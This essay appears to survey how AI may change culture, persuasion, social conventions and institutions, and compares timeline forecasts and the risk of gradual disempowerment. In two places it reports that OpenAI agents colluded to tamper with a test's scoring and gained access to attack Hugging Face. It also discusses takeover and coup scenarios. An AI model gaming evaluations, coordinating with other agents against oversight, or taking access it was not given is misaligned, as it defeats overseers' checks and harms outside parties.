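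A large change in any of these processes can transform a culture. Between 1300 and 1600, Europeans learned of gunpowder from China (a change in variation), began to print books (transmission) and came to prefer classical ideals in art (selection). This classification comes from Brinkmann and colleagues.

An idea can spread without doing its believers any good, as a frightening rumour does. Kulveit and colleagues, drawing on the work of Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, argue that the harm an idea could do used to be limited, because a practice needed living people to follow and teach it. If it badly weakened their community, the community tended to lose out to its neighbours, and the practice disappeared with it. For example, a village whose religion forbade planting crops would soon have starved or changed its religion.

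This limit protected communities much better than the people in them. A custom that made half the village miserable could last for centuries if the village still grew enough food and could defend itself. Harmful customs could also survive because they brought some benefit.

Some researchers criticize the comparison with biology. *An Evolutionary Framework for Culture* (2012) objects that people change ideas on purpose as they think them through, rather than passively imitating them. Acerbi, Charbonneau and colleagues (2021), in *Culture without copying or selection*, add that a tradition can persist if everyone who learns it alters it in the same direction. Songs might become simpler over the generations because singers prefer simple songs, or because each singer forgets the difficult parts. Likewise, if millions of people ask the same model to polish their writing, the results could become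 more alike even if no reader prefers them that way.

### What changes when machines take part

Brinkmann and colleagues call culture that machines generate or mediate **machine culture**, and argue that AI affects all three processes at once.

The clearest example of new variation comes from the board game Go. In 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol, partly with a move that, by the program's own estimate, a human had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing. The quality of professional play had barely improved since 1950, but it rose sharply after the match. Players copied some of AlphaGo's ideas and developed moves that neither AlphaGo nor earlier players had used.

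Whether a machine's discovery lasts depends on whether people can learn it and see that it works. *Human–Machine Cultural Evolution*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, describes an early experiment in which people copied a better strategy from AI, but later learners did not keep it. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025) tested this again with 30 small populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half of the populations, three of the eight first-generation players were machines. Later players learned from earlier ones without knowing which were human.

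In *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, most of the mixed human-machine populations adopted the best strategy and still used it four generations after the machines were gone. Every player in the last generation of these populations had learned from a machine through a chain of earlier players. The all-human populations mostly kept to a short-sighted strategy. The task had a measurable best answer, however, which questions about how to live usually lack.

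AI also changes how people pass on culture, because a chatbot, unlike a book, can answer a learner's questions. People have used language models to help revive languages close to extinction. But the models do worse with languages and communities with little text to train on, so AI editing could also make them less distinctive.

For years, recommender systems have helped select which posts and videos people see, usually to keep them watching, and writers and film-makers adapt their work to these systems. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could eventually become an audience for culture too. Ideas that AI systems easily understand and pass on would then have an advantage, and a harmful ideology could survive without healthy human followers.

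One early example is Sydney, a personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. The chatbot called itself Sydney and was emotionally volatile, defensive about its identity and sometimes hostile. Users posted the conversations online and journalists wrote about them, so these posts and articles became part of the text on which companies trained later models. A few lines of prompting could then produce a similar personality in models from other companies, such as Meta's Llama 3.1. Developers now usually adjust their public models to prevent this.

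*Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026) describes Sydney as a cultural pattern spread by the training loop rather than by humans. This account leaves out the users who found Sydney fascinating and the journalists who made it famous. The case shows that a pattern can pass from one model to another through published text, but people also spread Sydney, and companies could suppress it.

Human culture might flourish and still lose its influence. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and larger audiences than before but whose cultures are marginal in the countries where they live. In a more extreme version, culture changes too quickly for people to follow, and rival AI systems use them as a resource in ideological battles that people barely understand.

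### Are AI models more like markets than minds?

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, compare large models to writing, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use information that others have gathered. They reject the idea that AI is a new participant in culture. A market price condenses what thousands of buyers and sellers know into one number, but leaves out things such as pollution. A language model condenses an enormous body of writing in a similar way. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is drawing on what thousands of earlier applicants wrote.

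This does not make AI harmless or unimportant, since print, markets and bureaucracies helped to transform societies in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. But it does change expectations about who would steer the change. Kulveit and colleagues worry that people as a whole could lose their influence to AI. Farrell and colleagues expect struggles between groups of people, especially between those who produce information and the few companies that own the systems distributing it. They also expect new institutions to matter, as peer review and libel law did for print, though those earlier institutions came about only because people worked for them.

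It is unclear whether AI will make culture more uniform. Models are most accurate about what is common in their training data, which favours the ordinary over the unusual, but people could design systems that bring out the variety in that data.

Their claim that large models are not agents has not held up well. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) recount in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* that in July 2026, about 1,200 agents at OpenAI exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files while working together to tamper with the scoring of a test. This led to a successful cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The argument about ownership still holds, because it matters who controls a cultural technology whether or not the technology can act for itself.

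### Changes in words and writing

Vocabulary is one of the easiest parts of culture to measure. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, used words such as "delve", "meticulous" and "boast" far more often than people did. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024) analyzed over a million hours of human speech and found that these words abruptly became more common. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites a second analysis that found the same trend in 22 million words of unscripted podcast conversation. A change in speech is better evidence than a change in writing, since people rarely have a chatbot open while they talk.

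Similar words have spread in print. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) found that chatbots overuse words for related concepts, such as "importance" and "innovative", in very different languages. In most of these languages, the words became more common in news writing after ChatGPT's release, while comparable words did not. The finding is a correlation, and AI may have written some of the articles.

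Nobody seems to have chosen the new vocabulary. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* identifies this stage as the likely source of the overused words. If so, the raters and the companies that hired them unintentionally influenced how other people talk.

The change can also reverse quickly. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) tracked 17 words typical of AI writing in papers from a major conference on human–computer interaction. By 2024, eleven had more than doubled in frequency since 2021–22, but by 2026 seven of those were rarer than at the start. The study's preferred explanation is that newer models stopped producing them. Another possible explanation is that writers avoided words that had become embarrassing, though they did not give up all of them.

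AI also makes different people's writing more alike. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) describes an experiment by Padmakumar and He in which people wrote essays alone, with a basic language model, or with a model trained on human feedback. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) reports that essays written with the feedback-trained model were less varied than those written with the basic one. In another experiment, people who used ChatGPT each came up with more ideas, but the group's ideas were more similar because ChatGPT gave everyone much the same suggestions.

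Each writer can therefore gain while readers lose some variety. Using models from different companies may not help much, since *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) cites evidence that writing also converges across models.

*Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) found that when AI rewrites academic abstracts, it becomes harder to tell the writers' native languages. Scientists whose readers used to judge them by their English may welcome this loss of variety. The effect is probably smaller in practice than in the experiment, which had one model rewrite every abstract in full.

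### How well chatbots persuade

Chatbots can change opinions as well as words. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults each talk with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

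Models told to give facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points on average, compared with 8.3 for models told simply to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring arguments to the person added less than one point. Training had a much larger effect. A small open model gained about three points when a second model picked its most persuasive replies, which made it at least as persuasive as a much larger commercial model. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

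A second set of experiments tested whether AI could persuade people better than skilled humans. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters helped choose the issues, prepared in advance and could win cash prizes. They moved opinion by 8.3 points, and AI moved it by 4.6 points more. When participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, AI raised donations by about 21 pence per person, compared with about 7 pence for professional fundraisers.

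AI's advantage seems to come from how much it says. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When researchers limited it to the length and speed of human messages, it made about 12 and only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. False claims persuaded about as well as true ones, and participants could hardly tell them apart, so the accuracy of what they heard depended mostly on whoever had trained and instructed the model.

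Most of the effect faded. The researchers contacted 2,782 participants again five to ten months later.

| Persuader | Effect straight after the conversation | Effect 5–10 months later |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points |
| Humans | 7.3 points | 0.4 points (too small to distinguish from zero) |

The effect on donations had also disappeared by a follow-up about four and a half months later. But these were single conversations of about 15 minutes with attentive, paid volunteers. Someone who talks to the same chatbot every day might change more, or learn to ignore it.

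### Conventions among AI agents

If AI agents increasingly deal with one another, they may develop customs of their own. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) tested this in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* with a naming game, usually among 24 copies of one model. In each round, two agents each picked a letter from a list of ten. They gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent could see only its own last five games, and its instructions did not mention a wider group.

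With three of the four models tested, the whole group had settled on one letter by about round 15. Some letters won much more often than others, even where single agents had shown no preference. In a version with two letters, Q and M, new agents of one model chose each about half the time. But after an agent had played M while its partner played Q, and then Q while its partner played M, it chose M 85% of the time. An agent with the opposite history chose Q only 45% of the time. Over many games this asymmetry pushed the group towards M, a bias that testing agents one at a time would have missed.

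The researchers then added agents that always used the losing letter. The share of these agents needed to convert everyone else ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the letter. In a similar experiment with people, it was about 25%.

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, suspected that the models had learned from their training data how such games end. They described the game to 14 models, and most identified it and gave repeating a successful choice as the best move. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answered that the models had treated it as a game with one partner. If every agent had stuck to its first successful letter, different pairs would have kept different letters and the group would never have agreed.

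The reply is convincing about which letter wins, because the models could not have learned that from the published research, but it is less decisive about why the models agree at all. This may not matter much for predicting how AI agents will behave in practice, because their training will affect their behavior there too.

In 2026, Passaro and colleagues, including all three of the original researchers, extended the work to simulations of up to 100,000 agents based on four models' recorded choices. They also limited which agents could meet. Agents based on GPT-4o always settled on "she" over "he" in large groups where everyone could meet, but 100,000 of them with only four contacts each always settled on "he". In the most unequal network, a minority with few contacts had to make up about 35% of the agents to overturn a convention, but a minority of the best-connected agents needed only 3%.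 Whoever designs such a network, or gains control of its best-connected agents, could have great influence over the rest.

### From opinions to lasting values

None of these experiments measures a lasting change in values. Someone can start saying "delve" without any change in what they care about, and an agent can settle on the letter M without giving anything up. The persuasion studies come closer because they measure opinions, but a view on one British policy is much easier to change than a belief about what parents owe their children.

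Stronger evidence would look like the research on the plough, which found differences in gender norms among the children of immigrants long after their families had stopped farming. No comparable study of chatbots is possible yet, because nobody who has had them around since birth is older than about four. The lack of evidence therefore doesn't show that chatbots will leave values unchanged, but the fact that changes in opinion fade within months is evidence against the idea that a few conversations could remake people's values.

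### Is AI only speeding up what was already happening?

The economist Robin Hanson argues in *AI is Acceleration* that most worries about AI are really worries about the future, which AI would only bring sooner. Each generation has changed its values, often against its parents' wishes, and eventually become powerful enough to win most conflicts with them, yet parents have still made great sacrifices for their children. Hanson sees AI systems as descendants too, and expects their values to change and their power to grow in the same way. To prevent this, people alive today would need more power over their descendants than any generation has ever had.

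Hanson also thinks that culture was in trouble before AI. Competition forces companies to drop practices that do not work, but friendship, parenting and government now face much less of this pressure. He thinks customs in these areas have therefore drifted away from those that help societies last. He expects large companies to eventually impose more discipline on private life, and AI to speed this up. One reader objected that "adaptive" is too vague a word for culture. If it means good at spreading, the older cultures Hanson calls adaptive were not, because modern culture replaced them.

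The argument is a useful check on nostalgia, since few people today would want to be bound by their great-grandparents' values. But the speed of cultural change can matter in itself. Kulveit and colleagues point out that societies took years to learn to deal with spam and online radicalisation. A culture that changed much faster could produce new dangers before people had learned to recognise the old ones.

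The comparison between AI systems and descendants also depends on whether AI systems could have lives worth living. Parents who accept that their children will disagree with them usually expect the children to have such lives. Hanson himself says we have almost no data on which physical systems are conscious, so it is uncertain whether AI systems could have them.

### Would people still shape culture by what they choose?

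In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson accepts that AI may produce most culture but doubts that AI would take control of culture. He argues that if people still have most of the money, AI will have to make what they want, and few will want an ideology that favours human extinction. Some people will fall for addictive entertainment or destructive ideas, as some do now, but they will visibly do badly and lose status, while others copy those who are flourishing.

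Kulveit replied that this treats people's wants as if they came from outside culture, when culture largely forms them. Whoever produces most of the culture can therefore influence the demand for it. Being rich offers limited protection against this influence. Kulveit's example was political discussion on X, where anonymous accounts run by people with almost no wealth can influence what Elon Musk thinks.

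Davidson answered that people would still control this influence because they would own the AI systems that produce culture. But if a few companies own the systems, their choices could shape what everyone else wants. Davidson accepted that this might go wrong without anyone planning it, if the market rewards AI that flatters its users.

Another reader gave a reason for optimism. The French court read Voltaire, even though he mocked it, because few writers who supported the aristocracy were as witty. AI would make witty writing easy to produce, so even if supporters of human control paid for only 1% of AI's output, their work could be as entertaining as the other 99%, and people could choose it if they found its message more appealing.

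Sahoo strengthens the reply to Davidson by arguing that people don't notice cultural loss the way they notice losing a job, because someone whose wants have changed feels no loss. This is plausible but hard to test, as a person who changed their mind for good reasons would feel no loss either. Sahoo suggests tracking who makes popular works, who decides which ones spread, how often people talk to other people instead of AI, and how diverse AI's output is. These figures could reveal a shift that nobody had felt, but not whether the shift was bad, since a culture made entirely by humans can be cruel.

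### Using AI to improve shared knowledge

The abilities that make AI a risk to culture could also improve culture. A chatbot that persuades by making many factual claims could leave people better informed if the claims are true. In 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were much less accurate. By making persuasion cheaper, AI could also help a small charity compete with a rich lobby group.

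Recommender systems can be designed to reward something other than outrage. Brinkmann and colleagues describe designs that favour posts likely to increase understanding between opposing groups, and others that look for statements that people with different preferences can agree on. A town arguing over a new road could use the second kind to find the points that drivers and residents both accept, and spend its public meeting on the points still in dispute. Farrell and colleagues suggest having models with different perspectives debate one another, or search for connections between fields whose experts rarely meet.

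Someone has to decide what these systems should aim for. A platform that earns money from attention has little reason to choose mutual understanding if outrage keeps people watching longer. Sahoo proposes citizens' assemblies chosen by lot, with the power to set binding rules for AI that affects culture and to review new kinds of system before companies release them. This would give ordinary people a say before their preferences had changed. It would also give a public body power over what others may read and watch. A government could abuse that power, so courts would need to be able to overrule the assemblies.

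## How fast can AI-driven social change happen?

A country would probably need years to set up citizens' assemblies with real power over AI, and values usually change more slowly than laws. Yet some forecasters see a good chance that AI will outperform top human experts at nearly everything by the end of 2027. If they are right, most kinds of social change may have little time to unfold before a superintelligence, or a catastrophe it causes, determines society's future. Much of the dispute over whether AI's largest effects will be social or physical is therefore about timing.

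### Two intervals

The **institutional lag** is the time institutions need to change once AI is useful enough to change them. The **gap** is the time between widely useful AI and decisive superintelligence, a system so powerful that nobody could stop it or the people who control it. If the lag is shorter than the gap, social change can come first and shape what follows. Otherwise, superintelligence arrives in a society that still works much as it did before. A physical catastrophe could also end the gap early.

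Suppose a civil service takes ten years to hand its decisions over to AI. New technologies often spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as they reach the last holdouts. An S-shaped curve describes this pattern, where *t* is the number of years since AI became good enough for the work:

share of decisions made by AI = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.92(t − 5)))

The share is 1% at the start, 50% after five years and 99% after ten. The same lag gives opposite answers if the gap changes:

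- **With a two-year gap**, AI makes only about 6% of the decisions when superintelligence arrives. Officials still run the state, and the outcome depends mostly on the superintelligence and whoever controls it.
- **With a twenty-year gap**, the handover has been complete for ten years. Society has already settled, well or badly, how much say voters have over AI. A government that had lost control of ordinary AI by then would be unlikely to control a superintelligence.

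People who agree about how slowly governments change can therefore still disagree completely about which pathway matters most.

### Why change might take decades

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case for a long lag in Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed the world a great deal but did so gradually. They separate four stages that run at different speeds. Narayanan's slides on *AI as Normal Technology* illustrate them with programming:

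1. **Invention:** Researchers develop a new method, such as large language models.
2. **Innovation:** Companies turn the method into products, such as a code editor with AI built in.
3. **Adoption:** People start to use the products, for example to make simple apps.
4. **Diffusion:** The technology spreads through society, and organisations, laws and habits change around it. Software might become extremely personalised, for instance.

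Each stage has its own maximum speed. The program AlphaZero mastered games such as chess within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved through practice and feedback, but took more than two decades because companies could not safely let cars that drove badly practise on public roads. Much of an organisation's knowledge is also unwritten, so AI may have to learn it separately in each workplace.

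The last stage can take decades, as it did with electricity. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electric motors had little visible effect on productivity. Factory owners gained little by simply replacing steam with electricity. The large gains came when they redesigned whole factories around production lines, which also meant hiring and training workers differently.

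AI spreads most slowly where mistakes have serious consequences. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 uses of software that predicts how individuals will behave or fare, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most used decades-old statistical methods. This caution is reasonable. One hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. Its predictions were based partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

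In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor say they expect AI's effects to be gradual even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly. They also reject the idea that one breakthrough would change everything at once, arguing in *AGI is not a milestone* that AGI, unlike a nuclear explosion, would be neither unmistakable nor immediate in its effects. In 2026, Narayanan still expected the effects to take "decades, not months or years", as he told Persuasion in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*.

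Slow change can still be very large. Narayanan and Kapoor list concentration of power, mass surveillance, democratic backsliding and heavy job losses in some occupations among the risks of normal AI. They compare these to the upheavals of the Industrial Revolution. They doubt that such problems would threaten humanity's existence, but think they would matter far more than the catastrophic risks if AI is a normal technology. On their account, these social changes would have plenty of time to unfold.

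They acknowledge that their argument is more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself, and in September 2025 they thought researchers were nowhere close to that. METR has since found that AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic, although people still direct the work. This counts against their judgement and makes their argument harder to defend.

They also assume that AI gains power only as organisations come to trust it. They argue that a system that misread simple instructions would never come to control anything important. But the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 did not wait for anyone to give them access. A superintelligence that could do the same would not need society to adopt it, so slow diffusion would not delay it much.

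### Which transformation comes first?

Narayanan and Kapoor ask how long AI's effects will take, while Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) considers the order in which they will arrive. The order matters because an early change can alter who holds power, what people think about AI and what tools they have, all of which affect how they handle later changes. Forethought sketches three trajectories.

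In a **silent intelligence explosion**, AI has modest effects until a breakthrough triggers very rapid progress, suddenly producing extremely advanced systems that might be out of control. AGI would arrive in a world much like today's, with its main decision-making institutions largely unchanged. It would be most useful to prepare to automate safety research, and perhaps to plan a coordinated slowdown. Most other problems could wait until people had superintelligent help.

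In a **turbocharged economy**, AI takes on increasingly ambitious tasks and drives growth in many industries before the intelligence explosion begins. People learn by trial and error how to manage AI agents with roughly human abilities. Research speeds up but still needs humans. Some people become enormously rich while many others lose their jobs, and the groups in power may have changed by the time AGI arrives. Society might be richer, less corrupt and more willing to pay for safety, or it might be in turmoil, with small elites making the key decisions in secret. Forethought therefore suggests developing laws for AI agents and working to keep power balanced and liberal governments legitimate.

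In the **epistemics-first** trajectory, AI first changes how people find information, make decisions and coordinate, working in the background of platforms they already use. This could let governments and citizens see their situation much more clearly than anyone can today and make agreements feasible that now look impossible, but AI assistants could also mislead millions of people at once. Someone who expected this path would study such dangers, find ways to measure which tools deserve trust, and prepare plans that depend on large-scale cooperation. They would put less effort into plans that rely on today's ways of making decisions.

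Many people who worry about AI plan as if the silent path were certain. Forethought considers two reasons they might give. The first is that progress towards AGI will be too fast for weaker AI to change much beforehand. Forethought replies that existing systems already seem close to able to drive important changes, that technology rarely advances in large jumps, and that people can adopt a product quickly once it is good enough. The second is that a few well-prepared people could have unusual influence on the silent path, since hardly anyone else would be paying attention. Forethought accepts this in theory but doubts that such people are well placed to help in practice, and thinks they could also have a lot of influence on the other paths.

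Forethought suspects that the silent path gets too much attention because it is easier to picture AGI arriving in a familiar world than in one that AI has already transformed. However, it does not say that focusing on this path is clearly wrong.

People may also be able to influence the order of the changes. If the silent path is the most dangerous, they could try to avoid it by speeding up other uses of AI, such as tools that help rivals negotiate. They could also try to make the early changes go well. Only people alive before those changes can do this work, whereas far more people and AI may work on later problems. But some later problems need early preparation, and the earliest changes may be too small to matter much.

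### How far AI has spread

For AI to speed up the economy dramatically, firms would first have to use it widely. Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. Each round goes to 200,000 businesses, according to Willison (2026) in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*. Until November 2025, the question covered only AI used to produce goods or services. It now covers any business function, so an office that uses AI to draft emails counts. According to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms*, the new wording alone raised the measured adoption rate from about 10% to 17%.

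Under the new wording, AI use rose from 17.3% of businesses in early November 2025 to 24.6% around the end of September 2026, according to Census figures in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Willison puts the recent average at 40.7% among firms with at least 250 employees. If overall use kept rising at the same pace, half of American businesses would use AI in about three years.

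Businesses have predicted this growth fairly well. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 20–23% of businesses surveyed between December 2025 and May 2026 expected to be using AI within six months, slightly below the rate in the autumn. A Federal Reserve note (2026) found that businesses' plans at the start of 2025 were also accurate. So far, firms have adopted AI quickly, but without a sudden surge that would surprise them.

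Some surveys report much higher use because they ask different people. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports that 69% of firms used AI, based on a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) covers a Goldman Sachs survey of 2,473 people who had attended the bank's business programme. They may be keener on new tools than most owners.

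A firm also counts as a user whether it uses AI to run its accounts or to write one advertisement a week. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* draws on the Census survey to examine how many parts of a business use AI. Business Standard's *AI is transforming tech, but its wider revolution is still delayed* cites a global survey of workers by the consultancy PwC. The table compares simple use with measures of deeper use.

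| Who was surveyed | Simple use | Deeper use |
|---|---|---|
| US businesses, November 2025–January 2026 | 18% use AI in at least one function | 43% of those users have it in more than three functions |
| Executives in four countries, reported in early 2026 | More than two-thirds use AI regularly | Their use averages 1.5 hours a week |
| Goldman Sachs programme alumni, August 2026 | 86% of businesses use AI | 18% of those users have fully integrated it into core operations |
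| Workers worldwide, 2025 | 14% use generative AI daily | 6% use AI agents |
| US adults, August 2024 | 40% use generative AI | It accounts for 0.5–3.5% of all work hours |

Executives' hour and a half is about 4% of a 40-hour week. Nine in ten also reported that AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. Households have seen even less change. In *When will average people feel AI's impact?* (2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert calls AI a "rounding error" in everyday life because it has barely affected what people eat, how they travel or how they look after their families.

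These figures fit Narayanan and Kapoor's account well, but some are already old, and deeper use is growing. Among the Goldman Sachs alumni who use AI, the share using it for financial analysis and planning rose from 18% in 2024 to 42% in 2026. These businesses are beginning to use AI for operating decisions as well as marketing.

The evidence fits less well with Forethought's doubts about the silent path. AI research seems to be accelerating while most other work has changed little, which is roughly how that path begins. But it is hardly silent, because the acceleration is public knowledge and governments have a little time to react.

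### Forecasts of much faster AI

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which superintelligence arrives in 2027. On 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, gave the group's new forecasts for two milestones:

- A **superhuman AI researcher** is AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. All the forecasters think this will probably arrive in 2027.
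- **Top-expert-dominating AI** is better than the best human experts at virtually all tasks, and could automate all white-collar work. The forecasters give it a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. They rely most heavily on METR's estimate of how much Anthropic's progress has sped up, from which Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI has multiplied the pace of that progress by about 1.7. Extending the recent trend in how well AI judges which experiments are worth running puts the arrival of the superhuman researcher in July or September 2027. Extending the trend in how much staff say AI speeds up their work gives mid-2028. Adding METR's estimate to the group's existing model gives February 2027.

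The size of the revision is a reason for caution. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) barely changed their forecasts in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and felt somewhat more confident in them. Even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would speed up progress this much by November. If METR is right, the old forecasts were too slow, and the model behind them also deserves less trust.

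Outsiders cannot check the most important evidence. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but that the company redacted key data to protect its research secrets. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that timelines have shortened but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He warns against any plan that depends on AI arriving, or not arriving, in 2027.

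AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts in both directions. At the end of 2025 it pushed its forecast for superintelligence back to 2034, according to The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds', expert warns in 'doom timeline'*. By April 2026 its forecasts were getting shorter again, and its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028.

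These revisions greatly affect the two intervals. If widely useful AI began with ChatGPT in November 2022, superintelligence in 2034 would leave a gap of at least 11 years, while superintelligence in 2028 would leave five or six. A ten-year lag fits within the first gap but not the second, so revisions one group made in less than a year could reverse the answer.

### What shorter forecasts mean for social change

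Forecasts that advanced AI will arrive sooner weaken the case for social pathways, because they leave less time for those pathways to work. This matters most for gradual disempowerment and lasting changes in values, which both depend on millions of people changing their habits. In the extreme case, superintelligence could decide the outcome by force. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by Mother Jones, expects that AI emerging from an intelligence explosion could quickly develop new weapons and easily defeat humanity in a conflict.

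But the same progress could also shorten the lag. Factory owners had to rebuild their factories to benefit from electricity, whereas an AI agent can in principle start with a departing employee's files and email account. Very capable AI could write the new software, retrain the staff and redraft the procedures. In the civil service example, AI would have to cut the lag from ten years to four for half of the decisions to change hands within two years. A cut that large seems possible in a software company but is harder to imagine in a court system, where new laws need votes and appeals take time.

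Institutions can also suffer damage much faster than they can adapt. If AI replaced a large share of office workers in one year, income tax revenue would fall that year, but a parliament might need several more years to design and pass a new tax system. Rapid AI progress may therefore favour harmful social change over beneficial change, which usually takes longer to organise.

Some ways AI could change society hardly depend on how widely it spreads. A small group with exclusive access to advanced AI could attempt a coup before most firms had adopted it. Slow adoption might even help the plotters, because courts, journalists and rival officials would have much weaker systems. If forecasts of very fast progress are right, a sudden concentration of power becomes a more plausible route to social change than slow cultural drift.

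Superintelligence would not necessarily end social change. If it did what its owners wanted and nobody died, its largest effect might be on who held power. A short gap before superintelligence makes it less likely that ordinary institutions will change first, but the eventual transformation could still be social rather than physical.

The length of the gap is also partly a choice. If governments or companies delayed superintelligence by three years in the civil service example, the gap would grow from two years to five, and AI would be making 50% of decisions when superintelligence arrived, rather than 6%. Officials and voters would have time to learn from early mistakes and write better rules, but also more time to become dependent on AI. A delay that reduced the risk of a sudden takeover could therefore increase the risk of a gradual loss of control.

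## Would people notice and push back?

A delay before superintelligence would help only if people noticed that they were losing influence and could still do something about it. Voters can elect politicians who restrict AI, governments can tax it, and customers can refuse to buy it. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that these defences would work. In their account, the economy, the state and culture affect one another, so a loss of human influence in one makes it harder to keep in the other two.

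### How losses could reinforce one another

One full loop through the three systems might go like this:

1. AI companies make very large profits and spend part of them on lobbying and election campaigns.
2. The politicians they supported keep taxes on AI low and vote down rules that would require human staff.
3. More organisations automate. People get their news, advice and company from AI, and come to think of human decisions as slow and unreliable.
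4. Customers and voters accept more automation. Profits grow, and the companies have more to spend on the next election.

This loop can operate without anyone wanting people to lose influence. The tobacco industry was part of a similar loop for decades, using its profits to sway governments and public attitudes. Many countries eventually restricted smoking anyway, so such loops can break.

Whether it does depends on how strongly people react. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each trip round the loop raises the companies' political influence by 20%. After ten trips, their influence has grown about sixfold. If public anger also takes away a quarter of their influence on every trip, each trip multiplies it by 0.9 (1.2 × 0.75), and after ten trips about a third of the original influence is left.

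### Jedlička's critique

Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues that Kulveit and colleagues, like Kasirzadeh, include only the feedback that makes things worse. In their scenarios, society slides towards disaster and hardly anyone fights back. Jedlička thinks this is unlikely because disruptive technologies have repeatedly provoked organised resistance.

People respond to what they believe about a technology as well as to what it does. If enough customers believe that a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. Similarly, if the public blames AI for a wave of layoffs, the political effect may be much the same whether or not AI caused them.

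Beliefs can then lead to organised action on both sides. Jedlička imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists", such as investors and employees whose income depends on AI, opposed by people who have lost work or independence because of it. Many of the workers now under threat are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier displaced workers. In private life, some people may grow attached to AI companions and defend them, while others may feel that AI is limiting their freedom and rebel against it.

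Countries also differ. The European Union has strong traditions of workers' rights and social security, the Chinese Communist Party keeps tight control over companies and public debate, and the United States has mostly relied on voluntary measures. Jedlička therefore expects AI to spread at different speeds and with different results, which makes a uniform worldwide loss of influence less likely.

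Jedlička's main proposal is the idea of a **social singularity**, a break in social life that people cause because they *expect* a technological singularity. A technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which AI progress becomes so fast that it transforms everything. The social reaction must be strong enough to change how people develop, use or govern AI, so protests or slow regulation alone would not qualify.

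For example, voters who expected to lose their jobs within two years might elect a government that shut down the largest data centres. The forecast of superintelligence would then have helped to prevent it. But the same fear could produce a failed uprising, after which the government tightened its control for decades. Jedlička accepts that either could happen and that nobody can predict the timing.

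This is a good reason to doubt a smooth slide into disempowerment, but it does not show that people would win the conflict. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI surveillance and automated security forces could stop a revolt before it endangered the state. National differences may not last either, if countries that restrict AI have to copy their rivals to keep up.

### Can people respond to a slow problem as it emerges?

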